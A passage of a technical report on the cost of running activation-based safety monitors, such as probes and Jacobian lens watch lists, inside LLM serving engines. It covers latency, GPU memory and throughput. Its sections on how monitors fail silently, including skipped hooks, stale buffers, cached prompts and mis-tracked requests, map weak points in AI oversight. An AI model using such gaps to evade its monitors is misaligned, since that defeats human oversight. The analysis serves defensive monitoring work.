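| 1,000 words, 1 layer | 8.2 million | 0.012% | 16 MB |
| 1,000 words, 43 layers | 352 million | 0.5% | 0.7 GB |
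| 1,000 words, 43 layers, exact normalisation | 3.2 billion | 4.6% | 5.8 GB |

Applying the softmax to the watched words alone gives misleading results, because its denominator should include the score of every word in the vocabulary. As *Anthropic's J-Lens* explains, if all the watched words concern violence, their probabilities still add up to 1 for a question about the weather in London, so a violent word may get a high probability. The monitor should use the scores themselves instead. A monitor that scores only the watched words also cannot tell whether one of them is among the model's top ten, since that requires scoring all the others.

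*Anthropic's J-Lens* measured the overhead of watch lists on GPT-2-medium, running on one Nvidia L4 GPU. Without a monitor, each token took 18.3 ms. A list of 1,000 words at five layers accounted for less than 2% of the FLOPs, and a list of 100 words for 0.17%. The 100-word list increased running time by about 1.2%, or 0.2 ms per token, because the GPU has a fixed start-up time for each operation. The post concludes that monitoring with a short list adds almost no overhead during decode. That is plausible, but the test used an ordinary research library with a batch size of one, not a serving engine under load. Nobody appears to have published the latency of a Jacobian lens in production.

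### Fitting the matrices

An operator has to fit the lens once, and again when the model changes. The procedure of Gurnee and colleagues makes one forward pass on each 128-token text sample, then one backward pass for every number in the final hidden state. Each backward pass gives one row of every layer's Jacobian. On the Llama-shaped model, 1,000 samples take 8.2 million backward passes, which cover 1.05 billion tokens in total.

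If a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, fitting takes as much as serving a billion tokens, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. At an assumed sustained speed of 400 trillion FLOPs per second per GPU, this would take about 100 GPU-hours. Unoptimised code could take several times longer. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reached only 12% of its GPU's peak speed.

The lens can be fitted on far fewer samples. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on 10 samples beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, a similar method that trains its matrices to predict the model's output. More samples brought modest gains. According to the notes to *jacobian-lens*, about 100 samples are usable, which would cut the estimate to 10 GPU-hours. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls a fit on 10 samples "doable even on frontier models".

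Early layers take more compute to fit because each backward pass must run through more layers to reach them and their matrices converge more slowly. In *Anthropic's J-Lens*, the error shrank with the square root of the number of samples and was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many samples to match. Since early layers mostly produce noise, an operator can stop each backward pass at the start of the useful band. On the Llama-shaped model, stopping at layer 31 saves more than a third of the work.

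Fitting a Jacobian lens to a small model can take less than a day. Fitting on 100 samples took 40 minutes for GPT-2-medium on an L4 GPU. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online tutorial, reports about 11 hours on a laptop for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and the same number of samples. For some open models, the operator can instead download a fitted lens from collections such as *jacobian lens* on Hugging Face.

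Another collection, *jspace-lenses*, uses an estimator that needs less compute for Llama-3.1-8B. It runs 32 backward passes per sample, each on a random combination of the 4,096 output numbers, instead of one pass for each number. This is 128 times fewer passes. Multiplying each random vector v by the resulting vᵀJ gives a noisy estimate of the whole matrix, and the noise shrinks as the estimates accumulate. Processing 1,000 samples this way takes 32,000 passes, about as many as computing exact Jacobians on eight samples. The random method therefore covers a much wider range of text, but at that number of passes the random vectors alone would leave an error of roughly a third of the matrix's overall size.

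A fitted lens may need a correction before use. On GPT-2-medium, the raw matrices predicted the next token less well than the logit lens did, and *Anthropic's J-Lens* fixed this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix to each. The correction adds no computation when the monitor runs, because it only changes the matrix entries. A monitor may not need it, however. Gurnee and colleagues also found the lens worse at predicting the next token, but they do not regard this as a defect, since the lens is meant to find concepts the model is using without saying them. For an operator, how well the monitor detects misuse is a better basis for choosing the correction than next-token accuracy.

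### Tests of the lens as a monitor

Gurnee and colleagues suggest using the lens at scale to flag transcripts for review, but they do not consider it sufficient by itself. Its vocabulary contains only single tokens, so it may not clearly show a plan whose central idea has no one-token name. It may also miss well-practised behaviour. In their experiments, the model often carried out automatic tasks without representing them in the form that the lens detects, and the same could happen with a harmful habit that training has reinforced.

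A monitor can use the full vocabulary with much less compute if it reads only one position per request. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) applies the lens at the last token before the answer starts. It takes the top 100 words at every layer and counts how many belong to each of six fixed word lists, including one for danger and refusal and one for willingness to comply. On the Llama-shaped model, reading all 80 layers at one position would take 89 billion multiply-adds, the same as 1.3 single-token forward passes. For a 1,000-token prompt, that adds 0.13% to the arithmetic. The effect on the time to first token could be larger, because the accelerator has to read all 10.7 GB of lens matrices for that one position.

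Prosvirnin and colleagues tested six models with up to 9 billion parameters on 313 dangerous prompts and a control set of harmless prompts with alarming wording. Their main measure is the probability that a random dangerous prompt gets a higher danger count than a random harmless one. It distinguished models with strong internal safety mechanisms from those with weak ones, but an operator who monitors individual requests would need the false-positive rate at a particular threshold. The method would also save less computation in production than in testing, where one forward pass replaces several hundred decode steps and a call to a grading model. A production model has to write the answer anyway, so the method would save only the grading call. An operator also couldn't simply replace the full readout with a watch list, because the counts depend on which words make the top 100.

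In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer. The classifier is a logistic regression. Its inputs are the similarities between selected lens vectors and the model's hidden states at the ends of sentences and clauses, measured at many layers. Averaged over five datasets, its balanced accuracy was 0.749 on a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing methods (guessing gives 0.5). The competitors included probes on single hidden states, so part of the gain may come from reading more layers and positions rather than from the lens.

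Scoring should take little compute, since each comparison needs about as much arithmetic as a linear probe. But the classifier needs labelled examples of faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so it loses the lens's main advantage over a probe. The method also divides each piece of reasoning into phases by relative position, such as the first or last fifth, so a monitor cannot assign a token to a phase until the reasoning has ended. In this form, it can hold back the final answer but cannot interrupt the reasoning.

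## Reading hidden states inside a serving engine: the effect on latency

A linear probe needs only nanoseconds of arithmetic per decode step, but in published tests the code that fetches hidden states for a monitor has slowed the engine by between less than 0.1% and a factor of eight. The slowdown depends mainly on whether the engine can still run the model in its fastest mode and whether the GPU has to wait while data moves to the CPU.

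### Why a small hook can slow the whole engine

A program on the CPU, or host, launches each GPU operation by adding it to a queue, which the GPU works through in order. A launch takes a few microseconds. Assuming 5 µs per launch and 80 layers of ten operations each, launching one forward pass takes 4 ms. In prefill, the operations last long enough for the CPU to queue the next one before the current one finishes. In decode, especially on small models, they can be so short that the GPU often sits idle until the next launch.

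Serving engines avoid these gaps with CUDA graphs. At startup, the engine runs the forward pass for a fixed set of batch sizes and records the sequence of GPU operations. It then pads each real batch to a recorded size and replays the recording without involving the CPU. Every replay uses the same array shapes and memory addresses (Blum, Silberstein and David, *OrigaMI*, 2026).

Researchers usually read hidden states with a forward hook, a Python function that the PyTorch library calls when a chosen part of the model finishes running. Replaying a CUDA graph executes no Python code, so the hook doesn't run. To use hooks, an operator has to switch the engine to eager execution, in which Python launches every operation separately. Most of the slowdown comes from running without the graph, and the hook itself adds little.

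Copying data to the host can cause a separate delay. In a synchronous copy, the CPU waits for the GPU to finish its queued work and for the data to arrive. The CPU launches no new work in the meantime, so the GPU goes idle. Copying even a few numbers can cause this delay. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that enforces policies based on activation monitors inside vLLM. In one comparison, the researchers evaluated 15 features of a single layer on the host instead of the GPU. With 128 requests in the batch, throughput fell to 22% of normal for one set of features and 17% for another. They attribute the drop to a separate wait for each feature value.

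Yu and colleagues measured the two delays separately while testing their capture tool, DMI-Lib. They ran Qwen3-1.7B on 64 prompts of 128 tokens, followed by ten decode steps, and compared four ways of extracting hidden states and next-token scores.

| Method | Python callbacks | GPU waits for copies | Added time, prefill | Added time, decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | No | Rarely | 1.4% | 5.1% |
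| Hugging Face's built-in output | No | Yes | 106% | 11% |
| DMI-Lib with callbacks | Yes | Rarely | 22% | 64% |
| PyTorch forward hooks | Yes | Yes | 114% | 117% |

Waiting for hidden states to be copied mostly slows prefill, where one step produces them for 8,192 tokens, compared with 64 in a decode step. Callbacks slow decode more than prefill, because decode steps are short and the time added by running without the execution graph is a larger share of each one.

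### Capture as part of the graph

The remedy is to make the copy a GPU operation and insert it into the model before the engine records its graphs. Every replay then repeats the copy along with the rest of the forward pass.

In DMI-Lib, the programmer adds a small module wherever they want to read a value. The module returns its input unchanged and launches a GPU program that copies the value to a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate CPU thread moves the copies to host memory while the GPU continues with the next operations, and a buffer absorbs short bursts of data.

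LMSM avoids most of that transfer by scoring on the GPU. Its capture operation writes one layer's values for the whole batch into a fixed buffer. A single GPU program per policy then updates the evidence for each request before the model computes its next-token scores. If a rule requires stopping, that program forces the token that ends the answer, and the GPU never has to wait for the CPU. Only records of what happened go to the CPU, which processes them after the next forward pass has started.

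Blum and colleagues' system lets developers describe a monitor in a few lines of Python, including which layers it reads and what it computes. A compiler inserts the corresponding GPU programs into vLLM's forward pass. A result from one layer can affect a later layer in the same pass. One of their examples tests the hidden state at layer 12 and, if it resembles those from harmful requests, adds a vector at layers 15 to 23 that pushes the model to refuse.

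Because a recording is fixed, the operator has to install every capture point before the engine starts. The operator can choose which requests to monitor later, since a GPU program can read that choice from memory at each replay. Yu and colleagues store a list of requests to keep, and Blum and colleagues use a set of on/off bits per request. Blum and colleagues report no measurable overhead from monitors that are installed but inactive. An operator could therefore install several monitors and switch on those that need the most compute only for suspicious requests.

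Capturing activations can slightly change the model's output. A compiler normally merges neighbouring operations, but a capture point between them forces the GPU to write out an intermediate value, rounded to 16 bits. In Yu and colleagues' test on Qwen3-0.6B, capturing the hidden states between layers left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing attention queries and keys changed it. Attention scores are harder to obtain because fused attention kernels never write them to memory. Blum and colleagues had to write a modified kernel that exports the scores above a threshold.

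### Measured overhead

The broadest published test is of DMI-Lib, which Yu and colleagues ran on an Nvidia H100 with Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The prompts came from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot conversations, and averaged 211 and 247 tokens respectively. For offline processing, they used the Hugging Face library and captured the hidden states of every layer, the final normalised state and the next-token scores. DMI-Lib added 1.0–3.3% to the running time, compared with 20–43% for a hand-written generation loop that returned the same data and 21–57% for NNsight, a research library. With seven capture points per layer, DMI-Lib added 0.4–6.8% and PyTorch hooks added 34–60%.

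The online serving tests used vLLM, with requests sent at random intervals (a Poisson process) at average rates from 1 to 256 per second. Each method had to move the hidden states of all layers to host memory. At rates up to 16 requests per second, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the median time per output token. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 ms. The time to first token stayed close to that of plain vLLM.

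The version of vLLM Hook that Yu and colleagues tested, an IBM plug-in for reading a model's internal values, did much worse. Even at one request per second, it multiplied the time per output token by 5–8, because each hook made a synchronous copy and prevented graph replay. They also report that it multiplied the time to first token by 10–15. Their figures, 152–252 ms against 12–34 ms, don't quite support this, since 252 ms is only 7.4 times the slowest baseline, but the increase is severe either way. TensorRT-LLM, an Nvidia engine, took about twice as long per output token as plain vLLM when its debugging interface exported the same data.

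DMI-Lib's low overhead figures apply to chat with short prompts. In a prefill-only test, which produces hidden states fastest, a small set of capture points added 13–32% overhead, even though the link to the host could still carry the data. With 325 capture points, the data exceeded the link's capacity and the overhead rose above 570%. A service that reads long documents and gives short answers should therefore have a higher overhead than the 6% average that Yu and colleagues report for moderate online traffic.

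Gao measured a far smaller slowdown. Capturing the hidden states of one layer in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added no measurable latency for a single request and 0.067% at a batch size of eight. The forward pass for a single request took about 26 ms, and the captured data occupied 4–41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. The test covered only extraction and did not run a probe.

Gao's overhead differs from DMI-Lib's mainly because of how much data each test captured and where the data went. Gao read one layer, while Yu and colleagues read 32 to 40 and moved everything to the host. At an assumed 50 GB/s, moving even 4 MiB to the host would take about 80 µs, or 0.3% of a 26 ms pass. That is more than four times the overhead Gao measured, so the data probably stayed on the GPU during the timed pass.

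The two results are fairly close per layer. DMI-Lib adds 0.3 ms on Llama-3.1-8B, or about 9 µs for each of the 32 layers. Gao's 0.067% is at least 17 µs, assuming that a batch of eight takes no less time than a single request. Both are about the time a GPU takes to start a few small operations. At 9 µs per layer, capturing one layer of the Llama-shaped model would add 0.02% to a 50 ms decode step, and capturing all 80 would add 1.4%. On hardware that completes the step in 10 ms, these percentages would be five times as large. The estimate does not cover prefill, where the amount of data matters more.

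Zhang and colleagues measured how much capture and scoring together reduce throughput. On 4-billion-parameter models, vLLM kept at least 96.4% of its normal throughput with each of their monitors, which read one layer, at batch sizes of 1, 32 and 128. On Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it kept 98.6–99.4% with a monitor of the same structure, because the monitor's work per step stayed nearly constant while the forward pass grew. When the same kind of monitor used a Python hook and eager execution, vLLM kept only 35–49% of its throughput on the 4-billion-parameter model, so each token took two to three times as long. Some of that loss came from switching off other vLLM optimisations to score on the host, which reduced throughput by 15–19% even without a monitor.

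IBM has since rewritten its plug-in. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the plug-in now records its capture operations in the CUDA graphs by default and causes "only a small decoding overhead", but gives no figure. Yu and colleagues measured slowdowns in the old version, so their results can't be used to judge the new one. Blum and colleagues describe the overhead of ten applications on four models as negligible and up to a hundred times lower than that of existing frameworks.

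| Test | Values captured | Destination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | 1 layer | Probably GPU memory | 0–0.067% more time |
| Zhang and colleagues, in-graph capture | 1 layer, with scoring | GPU memory | 0.6–3.6% less throughput |
| Yu and colleagues, offline | All layers and next-token scores | Host memory | 1.0–3.3% more time |
| Yu and colleagues, online | All layers | Host memory | Under 10% more time per output token, up to 16 requests/s |
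| Zhang and colleagues, Python hook | 1 layer, with scoring | Host memory | 51–65% less throughput |
| Yu and colleagues, old vLLM Hook | All layers | Host memory, synchronous | 5–8 times the time per output token |

### Prefix caching and chunked prefill

When prefix caching causes a monitor to miss hidden states, the missing states often cover more than the system prompt. In a long chat, they can cover everything the user wrote in earlier turns. A probe that averages over the prompt would then average only the new tokens, so the same conversation could get different scores depending on what was in the cache.

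Turning the cache off solves the problem, but the engine then has to process many more tokens. If 2,000 tokens of cached instructions precede a 200-token message, the engine has to process 2,200 tokens instead of 200, which is 11 times as many.

Zhang and colleagues instead read the hidden state of the prompt's last token, which vLLM computes even when everything before it comes from the cache. Through attention, that hidden state can carry information from the whole prompt. This method adds almost no overhead, but the operator has to train the probe on last tokens, and the method doesn't work for a probe that looks for a short harmful passage anywhere in the prompt.

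Another remedy is to cache the probe's running state alongside the keys and values. A token's hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including it, so the same opening text always gives the same scores, apart from rounding. Engines divide the KV cache into blocks. A 16-token block takes 5.2 MB on the Llama-shaped model, while an attention probe with ten heads needs to save only 20 numbers, or 80 bytes at 32 bits each. The engine can save these numbers at the end of each block and resume from the last block that matches a new prompt. If the operator updates the probe's weights, the engine has to discard the saved numbers and process the text again.

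Chunked prefill splits a long prompt over several steps so that it doesn't delay other users' decoding. The capture operation still runs at every step, but it receives one piece of the prompt at a time, mixed with tokens from other requests. The monitor has to carry its running state from one piece to the next and detect the prompt's last token. Splitting the prompt also changes the rounding a little. When Zhang and colleagues switched on vLLM's default optimisations, including chunked prefill, the rates of successful attacks and false refusals changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

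A monitor also has to track which rows of the batch belong to which request, because engines admit new requests as soon as old ones finish. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when a monitor stores its state by row and doesn't clear it for new requests. Of 1,704 decisions, 904 changed, and the system released 878 answers to harmful prompts that it would otherwise have refused. Storing the state under each request's identifier prevented this, and no evidence reached the wrong request in 37,488 test runs.

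### Several GPUs

The Llama-shaped model's 140 GB of weights don't fit on one 80 GB GPU. Operators of such models commonly use tensor parallelism, which splits the matrices inside each layer across several GPUs. The GPUs usually add up their partial results within each layer, so each ends up with the complete hidden state, and only one GPU needs to capture it. If all four GPUs in a group capture it, they produce four identical copies.

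Some values remain split across GPUs, such as those inside a layer's attention or feed-forward block. For a linear probe, each GPU can multiply its part by the matching weights and send a single number, because a dot product is a sum of partial products. For an MLP probe of width 100, each GPU has to send 100 numbers, because the probe must sum the partial outputs of its first matrix before applying the ReLU.

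Yu and colleagues read hidden states without any communication during the forward pass. Each GPU captures and labels the part it holds, and software on the host combines the parts later. On Qwen3-14B, split across up to four GPUs, the overhead was 1.7–3.3% in offline processing. With capture on, four GPUs ran 2.22 times as fast as one, compared with 2.25 times with capture off. LMSM doesn't support tensor parallelism and doesn't start if the operator enables it, so its good results, including those for the 32-billion-parameter model, come from single GPUs.

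With pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. This doesn't make it harder to capture a single layer, but a monitor that combines several layers has to collect scores from several machines. If the monitor has to block an answer, its score must also reach the machine that releases the tokens.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small draft model generates several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. The engine discards the tokens that the main model rejects, so the hidden states from that pass include some for text that the user never sees.

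Speculative decoding can corrupt a monitor's running state if the monitor includes scores from tokens that are later rejected. Suppose the draft model guesses five tokens, the main model accepts only the first two, and the fourth has a very high score. A monitor that stores the highest score so far would keep that value for the rest of the conversation. It could subtract rejected tokens from a running average, but it can't recover the previous maximum after overwriting it. The simple solution is to update the running state only after the engine has decided which tokens to keep, and to hold the individual scores until then. For a linear probe, this means storing one number per guessed token.

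Speculative decoding makes integration harder because the engine has to send the monitor a record of which tokens it kept. LMSM does not support speculative decoding. Some draft models, such as EAGLE-3, take the main model's hidden states as input, so an engine that uses one already has code to extract them. Yu and colleagues found that vLLM's version of this code works only during prefill and only as part of speculative decoding, so a general monitor could not rely on it.

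### Holding output until the score is ready

A blocking monitor that scores each token from that token's own hidden state must hold the token for one decode step before the user sees it, even if capture and scoring take no time. The model picks each new token using the hidden state of the token before it, and computes the new token's own hidden state only in the next decode step. At 50 ms per token, the first token appears 50 ms late and the rest follow at the normal pace. A monitor that instead scores each token from the hidden state that produced it can avoid this delay.

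Most of the delay depends on how often the policy makes a decision. Zhang and colleagues tested one policy that decides once, after 64 generated tokens, and another that can stop the answer at any step. Their implementation holds the entire answer until generation ends so that a refusal can replace all of it. If it streamed text instead, the single check would hold back the first 64 tokens, so at 50 ms per token the user would start reading about 3.2 seconds late. If the model first writes reasoning that the user doesn't see, the check may be over before the visible answer begins, but it will have covered only the reasoning.

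The policy that checks every step avoids most of this wait, and it intervened after a median of 14 tokens. But it wrongly refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive caution, compared with 3.1% for the single check and 0.8% without a monitor. With streaming, the service also cannot take back text it has already sent.

Answers shorter than 64 tokens end before the single check runs, so the operator has to decide in advance whether to release them unchecked or refuse them. For a service with many short answers, a check on the last prompt token or at every step makes more sense.

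Zhang and colleagues also compared the added time with that of Llama Guard 3, a text monitor that read each finished answer. On the same 128 prompts, the text monitor added 9.6% and the single check added 3.7%. They did not deduct the time the check saved by ending refused answers early.

### Capture that stops without an error

If a Python hook stops running because the engine replays a graph, the server keeps answering requests at full speed without crashing or logging an error. The monitor raises no alarms, so the failure looks the same as a day without misuse.

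Capture inside the graph can fail in a less obvious way. If the copy into the monitor's fixed buffer doesn't run, the buffer still contains hidden states from an earlier step, and the monitor produces believable scores for the wrong tokens. One possible cause is vLLM's cache of compiled models, which speeds up restarts. Without precautions, the engine could load a version compiled before the operator added the monitor.

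LMSM has several protections against this. It includes the capture settings in the key that vLLM uses to look up compiled models, so a version compiled without capture doesn't match. At startup, it checks that each capture operation has run and returned data of the right width, and it does not start in an unsupported configuration. During serving, the capture operation writes the current step number next to the hidden states, and the scoring program compares this with the expected number to detect old data.

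LMSM also records, for each request, whether every required capture and check took place. If one is missing, the user gets a fixed refusal. Zhang and colleagues tried 11 unsupported configurations, and the startup check blocked all of them. They then bypassed that check and disabled capture for 384 requests, and dropped a single observation from each of another 32. All 416 requests would have received the refusal. The throughput figures above include the overhead of these protections.

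If the system refuses to answer whenever the monitor fails, a monitoring fault becomes an outage for legitimate users. Refusing may still be right when the monitor guards against catastrophic misuse. An operator whose monitor only selects conversations for later review could instead release the answer, log that it was not checked, and run the text through the monitor when there is spare capacity.

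Engine updates make such faults more likely because capture code depends on the engine's internals. LMSM supports vLLM 0.19 with the engine's V1 model runner, the component that executes the forward pass, while vLLM Hook v1 requires the V2 runner. Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on vLLM 0.17. The operator should expect to adapt and retest the capture code when the engine changes, even if the model and the probe stay the same. Regularly sending a known harmful prompt through the live server is an additional check that takes little compute. It would reveal a complete failure but could easily miss one that affects only requests with cached prompts or a particular batch size.

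## Accelerator memory

A monitor takes up GPU memory that the KV cache could otherwise use, so the engine can serve fewer requests at once. The loss is negligible for a linear probe, but a full set of Jacobian lens matrices can displace 8–43% of the Llama-shaped model's KV cache, depending on the GPUs.

### How the engine divides GPU memory

The model's weights take a fixed amount of memory. The forward pass needs working space for intermediate results, and the software that connects the GPUs needs its own buffers. CUDA graphs take extra memory too, according to vLLM's *Conserving Memory*. The KV cache gets what remains. To find that amount, vLLM runs a dummy forward pass and measures peak memory use, according to *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of the engine's startup. In an example from vLLM's documentation, a model with 2 GiB of weights needs 5 GiB before it has any KV cache, because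 intermediate results take 2 GiB at their peak and other buffers take 1 GiB.

An operator should allocate the monitor's memory before the engine runs its dummy pass, so that the engine counts it. Memory allocated later has to fit into whatever the engine left unused, and the server may run out of memory under load.

Suppose the Llama-shaped model runs on four 80 GB GPUs, with 10% of the 320 GB total left unused (32 GB) and 4 GB of working space per GPU (16 GB). The weights take 140 GB, and the remaining 132 GB holds the KV cache for about 403,000 tokens, or 201 conversations of 2,000 tokens each.

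Once this pool is full, new requests have to wait. *LoomKV* (2026), a paper on compressing KV caches, notes that they wait even if the engine has already stored their keys and values in CPU memory or on disk, because attention needs them on the GPU. Adding CPU memory therefore can't replace the GPU memory that a monitor takes. If running requests outgrow the pool, vLLM removes some of them and recomputes their KV cache later, which delays their answers.

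### What a monitor occupies

In the formulas below, d is the hidden size, b is the bytes per number, and L is the number of layers the monitor reads.

**Parameters.** Linear probes on L layers take L × d × b bytes, which is 16 KB for one layer of the Llama-shaped model. Lens matrices take L × d² × b bytes. Some monitors also store reference data. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) measures how far a hidden state lies from those of 300 or 600 example texts, called anchors, so that a probe trained on one model can work on another. Storing the hidden states of k anchors at L layers takes k × L × d × b bytes. For 300 anchors at all layers of the Llama-shaped model, that is 393 MB, or 24,000 times the size of a one-layer linear probe.

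**Capture buffers.** A buffer that holds the hidden states of one step takes L × n × d × b bytes, where n is the largest number of tokens the engine processes in a step. CUDA graphs use fixed addresses, so the operator has to size the buffer for the largest step even if most steps are much smaller. With 8,192 tokens per step, one layer takes 134 MB and 80 layers take 10.7 GB. A monitor that scores each layer immediately can reuse a one-layer buffer for all 80. If that monitor only reads decode steps, its buffer needs one row per request, or 3.3 MB for 201 requests.

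A monitor that exports hidden states needs a staging buffer on the GPU for data waiting to leave. If data arrives at rate p and leaves at a lower rate e during a burst of length t, the buffer needs (p − e) × t bytes. If data always arrives faster than it leaves, a larger buffer only delays overflow. For example, a 2 GB buffer fills in 0.4 seconds when data arrives 5 GB/s faster than it leaves.

If monitoring code keeps references to the outputs of L layers until the end of a step, the engine can't overwrite them as usual. Peak memory use then rises by about L × n × d × b bytes, where n is the number of tokens in the step, d is the hidden size and b is the number of bytes per value. This is as much as a capture buffer takes, but it is unplanned. Code that keeps the outputs until the requests finish needs L × d × b bytes for every token in the batch, including those from earlier steps.

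vLLM's own extraction feature also keeps hidden states for every token, but it plans for them. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature adds a dummy draft model, whose only function is to write the main model's hidden states into a KV cache of its own. The engine then manages them in the same way as ordinary keys and values, and they remain available when it reuses a cached prompt. For 8,000 tokens and four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, they take 268 MB. Like vLLM's earlier extraction code, the feature covers only the prompt.

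### The exchange rate into KV-cache tokens

A monitor displaces one token of KV cache for every 327,680 bytes of memory it uses. A linear probe displaces a twentieth of a token. One lens matrix displaces about 410 tokens, as does a one-layer capture buffer for 8,192 tokens.

| Item on the Llama-shaped model | Memory | KV-cache tokens displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 1 layer | 16 KB | 0.05 |
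| MLP probe of width 100, 1 layer | 1.7 MB | 5 |
| 300 anchors, 80 layers | 393 MB | 1,200 |
| Watch list of 1,000 words, 43 layers | 0.7 GB | 2,150 |
| Retrained copy of the final layer | 1.75 GB | 5,300 |
| Lens matrices, 80 layers | 10.7 GB | 32,768 |
| Capture buffer, 1 layer, 8,192 tokens | 134 MB | 410 |
| Capture buffer, 80 layers, 8,192 tokens | 10.7 GB | 32,768 |
| Staging buffers, 2 GB on each of 4 GPUs | 8 GB | 24,400 |
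| Weights of an 8-billion-parameter text monitor | 16 GB | 48,800 |

On the four-GPU server, losing space for 32,768 tokens shrinks the pool by 8%, from 201 conversations to 185. The percentage lost depends heavily on how much memory the weights leave free. On two 96 GB GPUs, with the same assumptions about unused memory and working space, the pool holds about 76,000 tokens, and the lens matrices would take 43% of it.

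The exchange rate assumes that the monitor's memory is spread evenly over the GPUs. With four-way tensor parallelism, each GPU holds two of the eight key-value heads, so a token takes 81,920 bytes on every GPU. Each token needs space on all four GPUs, so the GPU with the least free memory limits the size of the pool. If the operator puts all the lens matrices on one GPU, that GPU loses room for 131,072 tokens and the matching space on the other three goes unused, so the pool shrinks by a third instead of 8%. The operator can avoid this by putting the matrices for 20 layers on each GPU, because every GPU has the complete hidden state.

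When a monitor takes up a given amount of memory, models that compress their KV cache lose room for more tokens. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the cache size per token and layer as 4,096 bytes for Llama-3-70B and 1,152 bytes for DeepSeek-V3. The number of tokens displaced by a full set of lens matrices is d² × b divided by this cache size, where d is the hidden size and b is the number of bytes per matrix entry. The number of layers cancels out. DeepSeek-V3 has a hidden size of 7,168, so its matrices take less memory than those of a model with Llama-3-70B's dimensions, but they displace more tokens, about 89,000.

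Lens matrices usually displace a modest share of the KV cache on smaller models. *KVGuard* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting KV-cache errors, used KV-cache pools of 196,608 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 131,072 tokens for Qwen 2.5 14B on an 80 GB GPU. By the same formula, a full set of lens matrices would displace 8,192 tokens (4%) from the Llama pool and 12,800 tokens (10%) from the Qwen pool.

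The rate is different for memory that grows with the conversation. Keeping one layer's hidden state for every cached token adds 16,384 bytes to the 327,680 each token already takes, an increase of 5%. If memory per token rises by a fraction x, the number of tokens the pool can hold falls by a fraction x/(1 + x), so a 5% increase means 4.8% fewer tokens. Keeping four layers reduces the number of tokens by 17%, and keeping all 80 reduces it by 80%. *KVBuffer* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for models that use linear attention, which keep a fixed-size state per request instead of a growing cache. A buffer that added 12.7% to each request's state cut the theoretical maximum number of requests by 11.3%.

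A text monitor on the same GPUs as the model it monitors has to fit its weights and its own KV cache into their memory. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits, and its KV cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. A monitor also needs working space, which can be much larger than its weights. In *ProxyKV* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model used to help shorten a larger model's cache took 3.5 GB at rest and 26.7 GB at the peak of prefill. Much of that peak came from attention scores that a text monitor with fused kernels would not write to memory, so it is a poor estimate for a text monitor. An operator still has to reserve enough memory for the monitor's own peak.

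Probes therefore need far less memory than text monitors, but a full Jacobian lens saves little or no memory. Its matrices take two thirds as much memory as the weights of an 8-billion-parameter text monitor, and five times as much as those of a 1-billion-parameter one. A text monitor can also run on separate GPUs, where it doesn't take space from the KV cache, but the operator then has to pay for those GPUs.

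### Measured batch sizes and memory failures

Capturing one layer takes little memory in practice. The 4–41 MiB that Gao captured would displace 13–131 tokens of the Llama-shaped model's KV cache.

Yu and colleagues measured how capturing every layer affects the largest batch that fits in memory. They ran Qwen3-14B on an 80 GB H100 with 250-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, and used DMI-Lib with a 2 GB staging buffer to capture all hidden states and next-token scores. In eager execution, the largest batch fell from 183 requests to 180, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of up to 98% of the normal batch size. In compiled execution, which is closer to what a production service would use, it fell from 124 to 116, or 94% of normal. Each step also took 3.7% longer. Together, the smaller batch and slower steps would reduce throughput at the largest batch by about 10%, and the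 smaller batch accounts for nearly two thirds of that reduction.

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, so a 1,250-token request takes 205 MB of KV cache and a 2 GB buffer should displace about ten requests. The measured losses were eight and three requests. The test used the Hugging Face library, which, unlike vLLM, doesn't reserve a fixed pool of memory at startup, and some of the buffer may have fitted into free memory that was too small or too scattered to hold another request.

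The library's built-in option for returning hidden states, which keeps them on the GPU until the whole batch has finished, ran out of memory at a batch size of 64. On the Llama-shaped model, 64 ShareGPT conversations, averaging 760 tokens including answers, would produce 64 GB of hidden states from all layers, four times the size of their KV cache, plus another 8 or 9 GB of next-token scores. NNsight also ran out of memory at a batch size of 64 when it captured seven values per layer from Qwen3-14B.

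DMI-Lib captured a similar amount of data but exported it continuously, which avoided the failure. An operator who wants to keep hidden states until a request finishes should store them in CPU memory or include them in the engine's memory plan, as vLLM's extraction feature does.

### From batch size to throughput

Losing 8% of the batch usually costs less than 8% of throughput, because a smaller batch also makes each decode step faster. If reading memory takes up most of the step, its duration is proportional to W + P, where W is the size of the weights and P the size of a full KV-cache pool. The number of tokens per step is proportional to P, so throughput is proportional to

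P / (W + P).

On the four-GPU server, lens matrices reduce P from 132 GB to about 121 GB and lower throughput by 4.4%. On the two-GPU server, they reduce P from about 25 GB to 14 GB and lower throughput by 39%. Losing memory therefore reduces throughput most where the weights leave little of it free. The formula accounts for the KV cache that the lens matrices displace, but it ignores arithmetic, fixed delays, and the time the engine spends reading the matrices.

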